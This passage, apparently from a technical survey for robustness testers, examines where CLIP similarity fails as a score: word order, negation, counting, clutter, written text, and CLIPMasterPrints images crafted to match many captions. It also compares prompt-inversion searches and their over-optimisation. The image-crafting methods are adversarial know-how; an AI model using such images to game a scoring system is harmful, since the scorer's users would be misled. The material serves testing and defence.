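CLIP chose "on" and "left of" for nearly every photograph, so the middle-column results for those two phrases alone would wrongly suggest that it can recognise positions. The right-hand column is closer to a tester's situation, where the target text stays the same and the pictures vary. It averages 52.1%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. For a target like "a teapot under a table", CLIP similarity can help to find pictures with a teapot and a table, but something else has to check where the teapot is.

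The word models handle best can also differ between tests. In *Auto-Comp* (2026), most models did better with "above" and "under" than with "left" and "right". They often did best with "under", although CLIP did badly with that word in *What's Up*. Their accuracy also dropped when a picture had three objects instead of two.

*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) gives a milder account of these weaknesses. It describes CLIP-style models as slightly above chance on Winoground, a test with two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order. Delisle and Perona measured scores between 4.8% and 15.2% on it, below the 16.7% expected by chance. They also found that most encoders did slightly worse when longer captions surrounded the same detail with more context, which is a reason to keep the target text short.

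Replacing CLIP with a chat model that can view images may not solve the problem. On 200 of the CompoSET pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, about three times the rate of the best encoder. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, passed only 12.0% and 13.0%, and tended to choose an answer by its position. All three are now older models, so a tester should run the same check on whichever model will act as judge.

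### Negation, counting and written words

CLIP also tends to ignore the word "no". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested encoders on picking the correct description of a picture from four options, some of them with negations. Most did little or no better than the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%. SigLIP and AIMV2, two newer encoders, scored no higher than the original CLIP.

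CLIP probably handles negation poorly partly because captions rarely say what a picture lacks. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a count in which at most 0.7% of training captions contained a negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues report that CLIP still typically fails on queries like "a plain blue shirt with no logos". But they found a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation, and used it to make CLIP handle negation better without retraining. So the text embedding seems to carry some information about the "no", even though that information has little effect on the plain cosine similarity.

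To check that a picture contains no apple, it is safer to score it against "an apple" and require a low similarity, with a threshold calibrated for that purpose. The target text "a table with no apple" is unreliable because a picture of an apple on a table may score very well with it. Even the safer check may miss a small apple in a corner.

CLIP is unreliable at judging the number of objects for similar reasons. In CompoSET, 100 of the pairs differ in the number of some object, and Delisle and Perona list quantity among the categories where the encoders' failures are concentrated. When they needed to count the objects in their own pictures, they used an object detector. A tester whose target is "three teapots" can also count with a detector and use CLIP only to check for teapots.

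Written words in a picture cause the opposite problem, a high score for something that isn't there. Freiberger and colleagues cite earlier attacks on CLIP and similar models that add patches of text to pictures. A search that rewards similarity to "a teapot" could therefore settle on a picture of an empty table with "teapot" written on a sign. The calibration set should include a few such pictures, labelled as not showing the target.

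### Crowded and detailed pictures

CLIP summarises a whole picture in one embedding, so everything else in the picture affects the target's score. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) measured the similarity between photographs of everyday scenes and the name of each object in them. The average similarity fell as the number of objects rose. With more than six to eight objects, the photographs scored about the same as pictures of random noise. A low score for "a teapot" is therefore much weaker evidence that the teapot is missing if the picture shows a cluttered kitchen than if it shows a bare table.

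The object's prominence also matters. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) compared the ten categories that CLIP recognised best with the ten it recognised worst. The best were prominent objects or had little connection with other categories, while the worst were inconspicuous or usually appeared alongside something else. A tester who knows roughly where the target should be can avoid some of this problem by scoring a crop of that region.

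Extra detail may lower the score even when the target is large and clear. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, explain this with an approximation from information theory:

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v\mid t)\big)}}$$

Here $I(v;t)$ is the information that the picture and the text share, $I(t)$ is the information in the text, and $I(v\mid t)$ is the information in the picture that isn't in the text. If a text has 10 units of information, a plain picture that shares 8 of them and adds 2 of its own gets $8/\sqrt{10\times10}=0.8$. A richer picture that shares 9 and adds 21 gets $9/\sqrt{10\times30}\approx0.52$, although it covers more of the text. The formula is an analogy, since a cosine doesn't measure information and real scores are much lower, but it shows how a better picture could get a lower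 score.

To test the idea, Ba and colleagues took pairs of pictures in which people had preferred one, and added a third picture made from a more elaborate version of the prompt. CLIP scored the preferred picture above the other one in the pair 64.29% of the time, but it scored the elaborate picture above the preferred one only 52.80% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because the elaborate picture still didn't score lower in most cases. Ba and colleagues also ranked the elaborate picture first because of how they had made it.

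Rewarding CLIP similarity directly had a clearer effect. When Ba and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to maximise it, an automatic aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18, and a measure of detail based on JPEG compression fell from 313 to 280. A prompt search could similarly come to favour a lone church on a plain background over a church in a busy street. Calibrating with both kinds of picture shows how much their scores differ.

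### CLIPMasterPrints: one image for every caption

Freiberger and colleagues showed that an image can also score high with many unrelated captions without showing what any of them describes. They called such images CLIPMasterPrints, after synthetic fingerprints that match many people.

For a set of captions $C$, they searched for an image $x$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\min_{c\in C}\cos\big(E_I(x),E_T(c)\big)$$

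Minimising this loss raises the lowest similarity in the set. Each step adjusts the image to better match the caption that currently fits worst, until the image fits them all about equally well. If the loss used the average similarity, the image could score very well on a few captions and badly on the rest.

They made the images in three ways:

- **Stochastic gradient descent (SGD)** starts from random pixels and changes them directly, following the gradient of the loss for 1,000 steps. The result looks like coloured noise.
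- **Latent variable evolution (LVE)** doesn't need the encoder's weights. An evolutionary search proposes about 31 candidates per round for 18,000 rounds, the decoder from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns each one into an image, and CLIP's scores guide the next round. These images are also unrecognisable.
- **Projected gradient descent (PGD)** starts from an existing picture and lets each pixel value move by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. The result still looks like the original picture, with some visible artefacts.

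Each caption gave the title and painter of one of the ten paintings. The table shows the similarity of each caption to the painting it names, to the closest of the other nine paintings and to the three crafted images.

| Title | Real painting | Closest other painting | SGD image | LVE image | PGD image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mona Lisa* | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| *The Last Supper* | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
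| *The Starry Night* | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| *The Scream* | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| *Guernica* | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| *The Kiss* | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| *Girl with a Pearl Earring* | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| *The Birth of Venus* | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| *Las Meninas* | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| *Creation of Adam* | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

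The SGD image, which shows nothing recognisable, scores 0.54 or 0.55 with every title, well above any real painting. To two decimals, the LVE image only ties with *Las Meninas*, although Freiberger and colleagues state that all three images score higher than all the paintings.

The effect extends beyond paintings. For 25 kinds of object from ImageNet, a single SGD image scored higher than 99.92% of the real photographs of those objects, compared with 99.76% for PGD and 97.92% for LVE. On the 975 kinds of object not used in the search, the same images beat 74% to 89% of the photographs on average. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to related labels. When they tuned an image on half of the subcategories of "dog" or "vegetable", it scored nearly as well on the other half. PGD images made against BLIP and SigLIP, two later relatives of CLIP, also beat real photographs, so switching encoders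 doesn't remove the weakness.

### Does the modality gap explain them?

Freiberger and colleagues trace the weakness to the modality gap. They argue that real pictures can only get so close to their captions, so an image unlike any real picture might get closer to many captions at once.

Caption embeddings are close enough together that a single image could score high with all of them. If two arbitrary captions have an average cosine of about 0.5, as Liang and colleagues measured at the text encoder's final layer, then a vector pointing at the centre of all the captions has an average cosine of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, with them. An image whose embedding pointed that way would score more than twice as high with any title as a real painting does with its own.

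However, the SGD image's high scores must come from something more specific than being near the centre of all text, perhaps the fact that all ten captions name a famous painting and its painter. Freiberger and colleagues also scored the image with the caption "Random noise image", which the search had not used, and got only 0.24. An image near the centre of all text should have scored high with that caption too.

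They tested their explanation by moving the image and text embeddings towards each other by a quarter of the gap each, which closes about half of it. They chose this amount to preserve as much of CLIP's accuracy as possible. They then counted how many real photographs the fooling images outscored, using both images made to fool the normal model and new ones made to fool the shifted model.

| Image | Photographs beaten in the normal model | Photographs beaten in the shifted model |
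|---|---|---|
| SGD, made against the normal model | 99.92% | 3.2% |
| LVE, made against the normal model | 97.92% | 1.28% |
| PGD, made against the normal model | 99.76% | 1.92% |
| SGD, made against the shifted model | 76.64% | 63.2% |
| LVE, made against the shifted model | 48.56% | 38.64% |
| PGD, made against the shifted model | 52.88% | 44.64% |

The collapse in the first three rows isn't strong evidence, because images tuned this finely to one model might fail after any sizeable change to it. The last three rows are more informative. Images made against the shifted model beat fewer photographs, as the explanation predicts. They also did better in the normal model than in the one they were made for, which suggests that the full gap makes CLIP easier to fool. But they still beat 39% to 63% of the photographs with about half the gap gone, so the gap is probably only part of the cause.

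Chowers and colleagues add some theoretical support by proving that, under certain conditions, narrowing the gap leaves a model's accuracy unchanged and makes its answers less likely to flip when something disturbs the embeddings. They tested disturbances such as random noise and rewording, which are much milder than a crafted image. In Freiberger and colleagues' experiment, a PGD image looked almost like the original to a person, but the two embeddings had a cosine of only 0.29. That puts them further apart than unrelated scenes usually are, since Delisle and Perona measured an average of 0.61 between such scenes, though with a smaller version of CLIP.

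### Catching such images

Retraining worked less well than shifting the embeddings. Freiberger and colleagues trained CLIP to assign noise and LVE images to a special label. This lowered the existing images' scores, but a new image made against the retrained model scored about as high as real photographs did.

They also trained a separate classifier to spot PGD images by their artefacts. It was right 99.01% of the time on a test set of 10,000 images, half of them crafted. They trained and tested it only on PGD images, so the figure doesn't measure how well it detects the other two kinds. False alarms would also be a bigger problem where crafted images are rare. If it wrongly flagged 1% of normal pictures, and one picture in a thousand were crafted, it would raise about ten false alarms for every crafted image it caught.

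A prompt search is less likely to produce such images because the generator stays fixed, as with the pixel-level changes that Gal and colleagues found. The LVE images are the closest comparison because they had to pass through Stable Diffusion's decoder, and they scored much lower than the SGD and PGD images. Still, they scored 0.32 to 0.38, so they would pass any threshold that accepts the real paintings.

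A simple precaution is to set an upper limit on the score as well as a lower one. None of the paintings scored above 0.33 with any title, so a tester should look at any image that scores 0.45 or more before counting it as a success. This would catch the SGD and PGD images but not the LVE image.

Blurring may help with the rest. When Freiberger and colleagues blurred one small square of a crafted image at a time, the score dropped by 0.1 to 0.2 wherever the square was. The scores of real paintings changed less, and the change depended on which part they blurred. They didn't build a detector from this, and the LVE image's score dropped less than those of the other two crafted images. But a tester can easily blur or crop a high-scoring picture in several places and be suspicious if the score falls sharply every time.

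## How a search over prompts uses the score

How a search uses CLIP similarity is easiest to see in prompt inversion, because the target can be any harmless picture, such as a photograph of a campfire under the Milky Way. The score is usually the similarity between the candidate prompt and the target picture.

### Why tokens make the search hard

CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{37}$ prompts of eight tokens, far too many to try. The usual way to search a space this large is to follow the gradient, the direction of change that raises the score fastest. The text encoder allows this in principle, because it first looks up a fixed vector for each token in a table, and the score changes smoothly with those vectors.

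But the table has only 49,000 entries, and a small step away from one of them lands between entries. For example, moving the vector for "campfire" slightly towards the one for "lantern" gives a point that corresponds to no text, so nobody could type it into a generator.

A soft prompt is a string of freely chosen vectors, and a hard prompt is a string of real tokens. Every hard prompt is also a possible soft prompt, so the best soft prompt must score at least as high as the best hard one of the same length. But when Wen and colleagues tuned soft prompts for CLIP similarity and passed them to Stable Diffusion 2, the pictures had an average cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the web pictures they were meant to reproduce, compared with 0.70 for hard prompts. The search and the generator used the same text encoder, so a mismatch between encoders can't be the reason. *Prompt Recovery for Image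 Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that vectors outside the token embedding table carry little meaning for a generative model.

Wen and colleagues cite a study in which rounding a finished soft prompt to the nearest real tokens badly damaged performance. The problem also affects methods that round during the search, because they still adjust continuous vectors. According to *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), those vectors often end up in regions with no valid token.

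### Why most searches leave out the generator

Williams and colleagues explain why it is impractical for a token search to score each candidate prompt by generating a picture from it and comparing that with the target. With the settings recommended for one common method, a search scores 512 candidates at each step, which would require at least 512 pictures. Over 3,000 steps, that is about 1.5 million pictures for a single target. At two seconds per picture, one graphics card would need about five weeks.

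That figure is somewhat pessimistic, because two of the methods in the paper's experiments got close to their best prompt within about 25 steps. At 512 pictures per step, 25 steps would still take about seven hours for one photograph. With only one picture per candidate, the scores would also be noisy because the starting noise is random. Scoring the prompt's embedding avoids both problems.

Following a gradient back through the generator is also difficult. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) note in *Visually Guided Decoding* that the gradient tends to vanish as it passes through the many denoising steps.

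Some methods use the generator without producing a full picture. PH2P compares the generator's noise predictions at selected steps. Williams and colleagues are sceptical of this, because a prompt strongly influences the picture only during a narrow range of steps. When Kim and colleagues tested PH2P, it did worse on all four of their picture collections than a search based on CLIP similarity alone. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) runs a single denoising step for each candidate and applies a classifier to the U-Net's internal vectors. This gives some information about what the generator does with the prompt, using a small fraction of the computation needed to produce a picture.

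A search can run the image generator on every candidate prompt if there are few enough of them. In *PromptEvolver*, Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model (a chat model that can view pictures) write ten descriptions of the target, then combine and edit the better ones over five rounds. They generated three pictures for each of the 60 prompts, or 180 per target, and a run took a little over six minutes. A token search needs far more candidates because most of its random changes make the prompt worse, while nearly every description from a model that has seen the target is at least sensible.

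### Four ways to search

PEZ, the method that Wen and colleagues proposed, keeps two versions of the prompt, a continuous one that it adjusts and a rounded one made of real tokens. Write $P$ for the continuous version, $r$ for the target picture and $\gamma$ for the step size. Each step then does the following:

$$P'=\text{Proj}(P),\qquad P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla_{P'}\big[1-\cos(E_T(P'),E_I(r))\big]$$

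The function $\text{Proj}$ replaces each vector with the nearest one in the token table. PEZ computes the gradient at the real tokens $P'$ but applies it to the continuous version $P$. After the last step, it applies $\text{Proj}$ to $P$ once more.

PEZ's continuous version of the prompt lets small steps add up. Suppose the table has two tokens, at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and the gradient moves the prompt 0.1 to the right at each step. A method that rounds to the nearest token after every step moves from 0 to 0.1 and returns to 0 each time. The continuous version reaches 0.6 after six steps, where the nearest token is 1. Wen and colleagues took the idea from the training of neural networks whose weights can have only a few values, where the same problem comes up.

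PEZ doesn't stay at a good prompt after finding one. Williams and colleagues saw its score swing widely, with sharp peaks well above the average, so the program has to save the highest-scoring prompt so far.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method developed for language models, searches only over real tokens. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement at each position would improve the score. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at position $i$, and $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the table vectors of two tokens, replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the loss by roughly $(e_b-e_a)\cdot g_i$. This estimate is accurate only for small changes to the vector, and replacing a token makes a large change. GCG therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist replacements, then computes the exact score for a random sample of the shortlist and keeps the best replacement.

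Random token replacement doesn't use the gradient. At each step it tries a batch of random single-token changes and keeps the best. It has to replace whole tokens because if it only added a little random noise to a token's vector, the nearest real token would usually still be the old one.

The last approach builds the prompt from left to right and asks a language model how natural each new token would be. AutoDAN, another method first used on language models, starts from a few words such as "Image of a". It shortlists next tokens by adding the gradient's estimate to the log of the language model's probability, and then checks the shortlist exactly. Kim and colleagues' method, VGD, does without gradients. It looks for the text $T$ that maximises

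$$P_{\text{CLIP}}(r\mid T)\;P_{\text{LM}}(T)^{\alpha}$$

where the first factor rewards a match with the picture, the second rewards natural wording, and $\alpha$ (0.67 in their experiments) sets the balance. VGD keeps ten partial prompts at a time, extends each with the ten tokens that the language model finds likeliest, and keeps the best ten of the resulting hundred.

| Method | What it needs | Candidates scored exactly per step | Typical output |
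|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Gradients from the text encoder | 1 | Real words mixed with fragments |
| GCG | Gradients from the text encoder | 512 | Mostly fragments, a few relevant words |
| Random replacement | Scores only | 512 | Mostly fragments, a few relevant words |
| Token by token with a language model | A language model and scores; AutoDAN also needs gradients | About 512 (AutoDAN) or 100 (VGD) | Phrases that read almost like English |

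Williams and colleagues compared these approaches (with AutoDAN as the token-by-token method) on 100 human-written Stable Diffusion prompts. They made ten pictures from each prompt, recovered a prompt from every picture, and generated two new pictures from each recovered prompt. GCG and AutoDAN reached the highest CLIP similarity between recovered prompt and picture, with PEZ close behind. But PEZ's prompts produced pictures closer to the originals than the other searches' prompts did, although ordinary captioning models often did better still. PEZ was also the fastest of the four, because each step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the encoder.

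GCG did hardly any better than random replacement on the resulting pictures. Williams and colleagues list this as an open question, since only GCG uses gradient information. Perhaps the gradient gives such a rough estimate of the effect of swapping tokens that both methods improve the prompt mainly through exact scoring. The result is encouraging for testers who don't have access to the encoder's gradients.

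### Why the prompts come out as gibberish

Only AutoDAN with its language model produced readable prompts in that comparison. For a picture of a goblin covered in moss, the other searches found relevant words such as "orc", "grassy" and "trees", but surrounded them with fragments and punctuation. GCG's prompt contained "criticalrole", the name of a web series based on the game Dungeons & Dragons. A single token like this can evoke many things associated with goblins, while "a", "with" and "the" use up space in the prompt and add little to the score. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the search also picked emojis, one of which seemed to stand for both the trees in a picture and its colours.

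Kim and colleagues give a more formal reason. The ideal prompt $T$ for a target $r$ is the one that makes the target most probable, and by Bayes' theorem

$$P(r\mid T)=\frac{P(r)\,P(T\mid r)}{P(T)}$$

The target is fixed, so the search in effect maximises $P(T\mid r)/P(T)$. Suppose a plain caption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being what someone writes for this picture, and a 1 in 100,000 chance for pictures in general. Its ratio is 100. An odd string with chances of 1 in a million and 1 in a billion has a ratio of 1,000, so it scores higher than the plain caption even though almost nobody would write it.

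This argument is about the probability that a generator produces the picture, which CLIP similarity only approximates. CLIP's training probably adds another reason. It lowered the scores of wrong captions, but people had written those captions for real pictures, and few of them can have looked like strings of fragments. Training would therefore rarely have lowered the scores of such strings.

VGD multiplies by $P(T)$ to counteract the division. Kim and colleagues measured the effect on pictures from Lexica.art, a collection of AI-generated paintings with their original prompts. The scores in the second column compare each generated picture with its target, and those in the third compare the recovered prompt's wording with the original's.

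| Version of VGD | Picture similarity | Similarity of wording |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and language model | 0.735 | 0.801 |
| CLIP only | 0.768 | 0.751 |
| Language model only | 0.487 | 0.791 |

Natural wording lowered picture similarity by 0.033 here. Another CLIP model measured the similarity, so it is unclear how much of that drop a person would see.

Another remedy is to ban unlikely tokens. Choi, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable*, used reinforcement learning to train a small network to pick tokens, with CLIP similarity as the reward. At each position, the network could choose only from the 10,000 tokens that a language model ranked most likely, about a fifth of the vocabulary. They used GPT-4V, an older chat model that can view pictures, to rate the prompts' readability from 1 to 5. On three collections of ten pictures each, their prompts averaged 2.3 to 3.6,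 compared with 1.7 to 2.1 for PEZ. So the filter helped, but the prompts were still only moderately readable, and the search took longer than gradient-based searches.

Readable prompts can be easier to edit. When Kim and colleagues edited recovered prompts to ask for four wolves, VGD's prompt produced them and PEZ's did not. It is also harder for researchers to find out why a prompt works when they can't tell what each token does.

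### What PEZ achieved

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on four collections: LAION (pictures from the web), MS-COCO (everyday scenes), Celeb-A (portraits of celebrities) and Lexica.art. They took 100 pictures from each and averaged the results over five runs. The search used OpenCLIP ViT-H, which has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2, which generated the final pictures. They used the larger OpenCLIP ViT-G to score those pictures against their targets.

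"Hard Prompts Made Easy" compared PEZ with two older gradient methods, which both round the prompt to real tokens after every step, and with CLIP Interrogator, a popular tool for describing pictures. CLIP Interrogator starts from an automatic caption and has a bank of more than 100,000 artist names and prompt-writing terms. It adds the phrases that CLIP scores highest for the picture until the prompt reaches CLIP's limit of 77 tokens.

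| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS-COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| PEZ, tokens from the phrase bank only | 8 | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.629 | 0.740 |
| AutoPrompt (rounds every step) | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt (rounds every step) | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
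| CLIP Interrogator, shortened | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

With eight tokens, PEZ scored within 0.01 of CLIP Interrogator's much longer prompts on LAION and beat them on portraits, for which CLIP Interrogator's phrase bank has few suitable words. CLIP Interrogator's clearest lead was on Lexica.art, and its bank contains most of the phrases people used in those prompts. Its prompts did badly when shortened to eight tokens, but that comparison is harsh because the tool wasn't designed to write such short descriptions.

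PEZ scored only 0.003 to 0.019 higher than the two methods that round after every step, so keeping a continuous version of the prompt may matter less for the final score than the two-token example suggests. It may still save effort, because Wen and colleagues found that the older methods could get stuck without careful tuning of the step size.

Limiting PEZ to tokens from the phrase bank improved the pictures on all four collections. The limit can't raise the best CLIP similarity the search could reach, since every prompt it allows was available before. The pictures may have improved because the excluded tokens include many that CLIP's encoders score highly but the generator can't turn into anything recognisable. The search might also work better with fewer tokens to choose from.

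When Wen and colleagues joined two of the prompts, one for painted horses on a beach and one for a sunset in a forest, the generator drew both in one picture. They also replaced the target picture with a long prompt and searched for a shorter one with a similar text embedding. Prompts of only three or four tokens still produced pictures that resembled those from the original prompt.

### Longer prompts and over-optimisation

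PEZ is also a clear example of over-optimisation, because beyond about 16 tokens, longer prompts kept improving its search score but not the pictures. Kim and colleagues later ran PEZ at three prompt lengths, with a slightly newer version of the generator, and measured how similar the generated pictures were to their targets.

| Tokens | LAION | MS-COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
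| 16 | 0.538 | 0.687 | 0.622 | 0.743 |
| 32 | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.619 | 0.745 |
| 64 | 0.507 | 0.670 | 0.584 | 0.728 |

Lengthening the prompts from 16 to 64 tokens made the pictures worse on every collection, by 0.015 to 0.038. The decline is modest, but the longer prompts had four times as many tokens and could have described the target in far more detail.

A likely cause is that the search fits only CLIP's summary vector to the target, while the U-Net receives every token vector. The search may therefore keep a fragment that moves the summary vector toward the target but makes the U-Net draw something unrelated. With more tokens, the search has more chances to pick such fragments.

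VGD's pictures improved with longer prompts on all four collections, for example from 0.484 at 16 tokens to 0.511 at 64 on LAION. Its language model presumably keeps out most of the fragments that raise the score without improving the picture. At 16 tokens, though, PEZ's pictures were better than VGD's on all four collections.

Results can get worse with longer prompts because the search has over-optimised the score or because it has failed to find high-scoring prompts. Choi and colleagues ran into the second problem. Their method did best at 32 tokens and worse at 64 and 128, measured by the CLIP similarity between prompt and target, which the search was trying to raise. The search had trouble finding good prompts in such a large space. A tester who sees results get worse with length should therefore check the search score too. If it is still rising, the search has over-optimised, and if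 it is also falling, the search is failing.

The table also shows that a score means little outside its own experiment. On LAION, PEZ scored 0.697 in Wen and colleagues' experiments and 0.538 in Kim and colleagues', although its scores on MS-COCO were close. The most likely reason is that the two groups sampled different web pictures, since LAION contains almost anything. Buchnick and colleagues report a third LAION score for PEZ, 0.63.

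### A second CLIP model as judge

All these picture scores come from CLIP models. Wen and colleagues describe the larger model as a neutral measure because the search didn't use it. Scoring with that model rules out the crudest problem, a prompt that exploits the exact weights of the model used in the search. Whether it rules out more depends on how much the two models have in common.

The full names of the search model and the judge that Kim and colleagues used show that both were trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures. Both were also trained on the same kind of matching task. If that training causes the search model to ignore word order, or to score a picture highly because it contains the right written word, the judge probably has the same flaw.

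This makes one of Kim and colleagues' results hard to interpret. When they replaced the search model with each of two original OpenAI CLIP models, picture similarity on Lexica.art fell from 0.735 to 0.655 and 0.626. They conclude that the search should use the same encoder as the generator. That is plausible, but the replacement models were also trained on different data from the judge, so part of the drop could have come from the search model resembling the judge less. Repeating the test with a judge unrelated to CLIP would help separate the two effects.

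Buchnick and colleagues come closer to such a test. They ran their search with each of four similarity measures and scored the results with all four. They report following the common practice of using one CLIP model to guide the search and a different one to score the results. The other measures were SigLIP and BLIP, both relatives of CLIP, and DreamSim, which was trained to match people's judgements of visual similarity. As a baseline, they had the same vision-language model write 60 prompts at once and took the best. The table gives the change from that baseline, as a range over five collections of 100 pictures each.

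| Judge | Change when CLIP guided the search | Change when the judge's own measure guided it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +0.04 to +0.05 | +0.04 to +0.05 |
| SigLIP | +0.01 to +0.02 | +0.04 |
| BLIP | 0 to +0.01 | +0.03 to +0.04 |
| DreamSim | −0.01 | +0.01 to +0.02 |

The measures use different scales, so the last column shows how much a search could improve each one by targeting it directly. Searching with CLIP captured a quarter to half of that possible gain on SigLIP, at most a third on BLIP and none on DreamSim, where the pictures got slightly worse. DreamSim isn't fully independent either, since it combines features from CLIP, OpenCLIP and a network trained only on pictures. The loss of 0.01 is small, and the baseline prompt was also chosen by a score, so the comparison may favour whichever measure was used to choose it. But the loss appears in all five collections. If the only check had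 been another CLIP model, the search would have looked like a clear success.

Buchnick and colleagues also asked 94 volunteers which of two pictures was closer to the target, one from their search or one from the baseline. The volunteers chose the search's picture 521 times out of 956 (54.5%). The search pictures came equally from searches with each of the four measures, so this result doesn't show how well CLIP alone works. For portraits, the volunteers preferred the baseline by 108 to 84, although each search had raised its own measure there. That difference could be due to chance.

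People rarely make such comparisons in this research. According to *PROVE* (2026), the published tests of prompt inversion methods rely on CLIP similarity, on how well the sets of pictures from the original and recovered prompts match, and on people's ratings of how interpretable the prompts are. Those ratings can't show whether the generator drew the campfire, because people are rating the prompt and not the picture.

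## Checking whether a higher score means a closer picture

CLIP similarity suits a search because it takes little compute, always gives a prompt the same score and is often informative. Williams and colleagues repeated their analysis at 75 points spread over the 3,000 steps of PEZ, GCG and random replacement to see how quickly each method improved. With GCG and random replacement, both the CLIP similarity and the closeness of the resulting pictures improved quickly in the first 25 steps or so and then nearly stopped improving. PEZ improved more slowly on both. So a rising score early in a search probably means closer pictures.

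Ba and colleagues also consider CLIP effective for judging low- and medium-quality pictures but biased against the best ones, so their reward uses CLIP similarity only up to a threshold. A tester can trust CLIP similarity to separate a complete miss from a rough match, but it is much less clear that a candidate scoring 0.36 is better than one scoring 0.30.

### Prompts that outscore the original

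Williams and colleagues could test whether a higher score means a closer picture better than most because they knew the prompt behind every picture. For each of their 100 prompts, they compared the 10 original pictures with the 20 made from recovered prompts, all generated with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Besides the token searches, the tests included two methods that don't maximise CLIP similarity. BLIP-2, an automatic captioner, describes the picture. PRISM has a vision-language model (here GPT-4o-mini) write a prompt, look at the picture a generator makes from it, and revise the prompt. PRISM made six attempts in parallel, with five rounds each, and the model then chose the best prompt.

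Every token search found prompts with a higher CLIP similarity to the pictures than the original prompts had. Details that the original prompts didn't specify, such as the colour of a hat, can explain part of this increase, because a recovered prompt can gain similarity by describing them. But the captioner and PRISM could describe those details too, and both scored lower than every search. A better test for over-optimisation is whether the searches' higher scores came with closer pictures.

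To measure that, Williams and colleagues used two standard distances between sets of pictures. Both start from the features that an image-recognition network computes for each picture. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features in the two sets:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

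The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares how similar pictures are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Lower is better for both KID and FID. With few pictures, FID comes out far too high because the covariances are poorly estimated. KID doesn't have this bias, so its average for two sets from the same source is zero, and individual estimates can be slightly negative.

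| Source of the prompt | CLIP similarity to the pictures | FID | KID | Similarity of wording to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Below every search | 209.8 | −0.001 | 1 |
| PRISM | Below every search | 262.0 | 0.0385 | 0.440 |
| BLIP-2 captioner | Below every search | 270.1 | 0.0489 | 0.397 |
| PEZ | Among the top three searches | 280.4 | 0.0482 | 0.346 |

The first row gives the values to aim for. Even new pictures from the original prompts have an FID of 209.8, so that is the best realistic result. PRISM's FID is about 52 points higher, the captioner's about 60 and PEZ's about 71. The last column uses a text encoder other than CLIP and also ranks PRISM first and PEZ last of the three methods.

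KID and FID rank the captioner and PEZ differently. KID puts PEZ ahead by 0.0007, which is tiny compared with PRISM's lead of about 0.01 over both. KID is more reliable than FID with so few pictures, so PEZ and the captioner are best treated as tied. This weakens the paper's conclusion that good captioners often produce closer pictures than the searches do. The captioner did better than GCG and random replacement, whose pictures were further from the originals than PEZ's, but not clearly better than PEZ.

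The other conclusion, that CLIP similarity is a poor proxy for this purpose, doesn't depend on the captioner. CLIP similarity ranks PEZ above PRISM, although FID, KID and wording all put PRISM first. It also ranks GCG above PEZ, although PEZ's pictures were closer.

PRISM's lead is harder to explain because, unlike the searches, PRISM both writes natural language and uses generated pictures while it works. Williams and colleagues' tests of AutoDAN help to separate these two factors. AutoDAN's pictures were about as close to the originals as those from the captioning methods when it ran with its language model, but no closer than GCG's when it ran without it. Since AutoDAN doesn't use generated pictures, natural wording seems to account for much of the difference.

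A robustness tester can use these results to judge the score, but not to choose a method, because a captioner given a picture of a teapot will write "teapot", which is useless as an adversarial prompt. Williams and colleagues also warn that a few models dominate this area and that the trends may not hold for newer ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is now an old generator, and FID and KID are themselves proxies for what people see.

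### Searches that change the picture directly

More recent evidence comes from methods that raise a score by adjusting the starting noise, the denoising steps or the finished picture instead of searching for a prompt. These methods can change a picture in ways that no prompt would, so their results show how bad over-optimisation can get, but not how often it happens with prompts.

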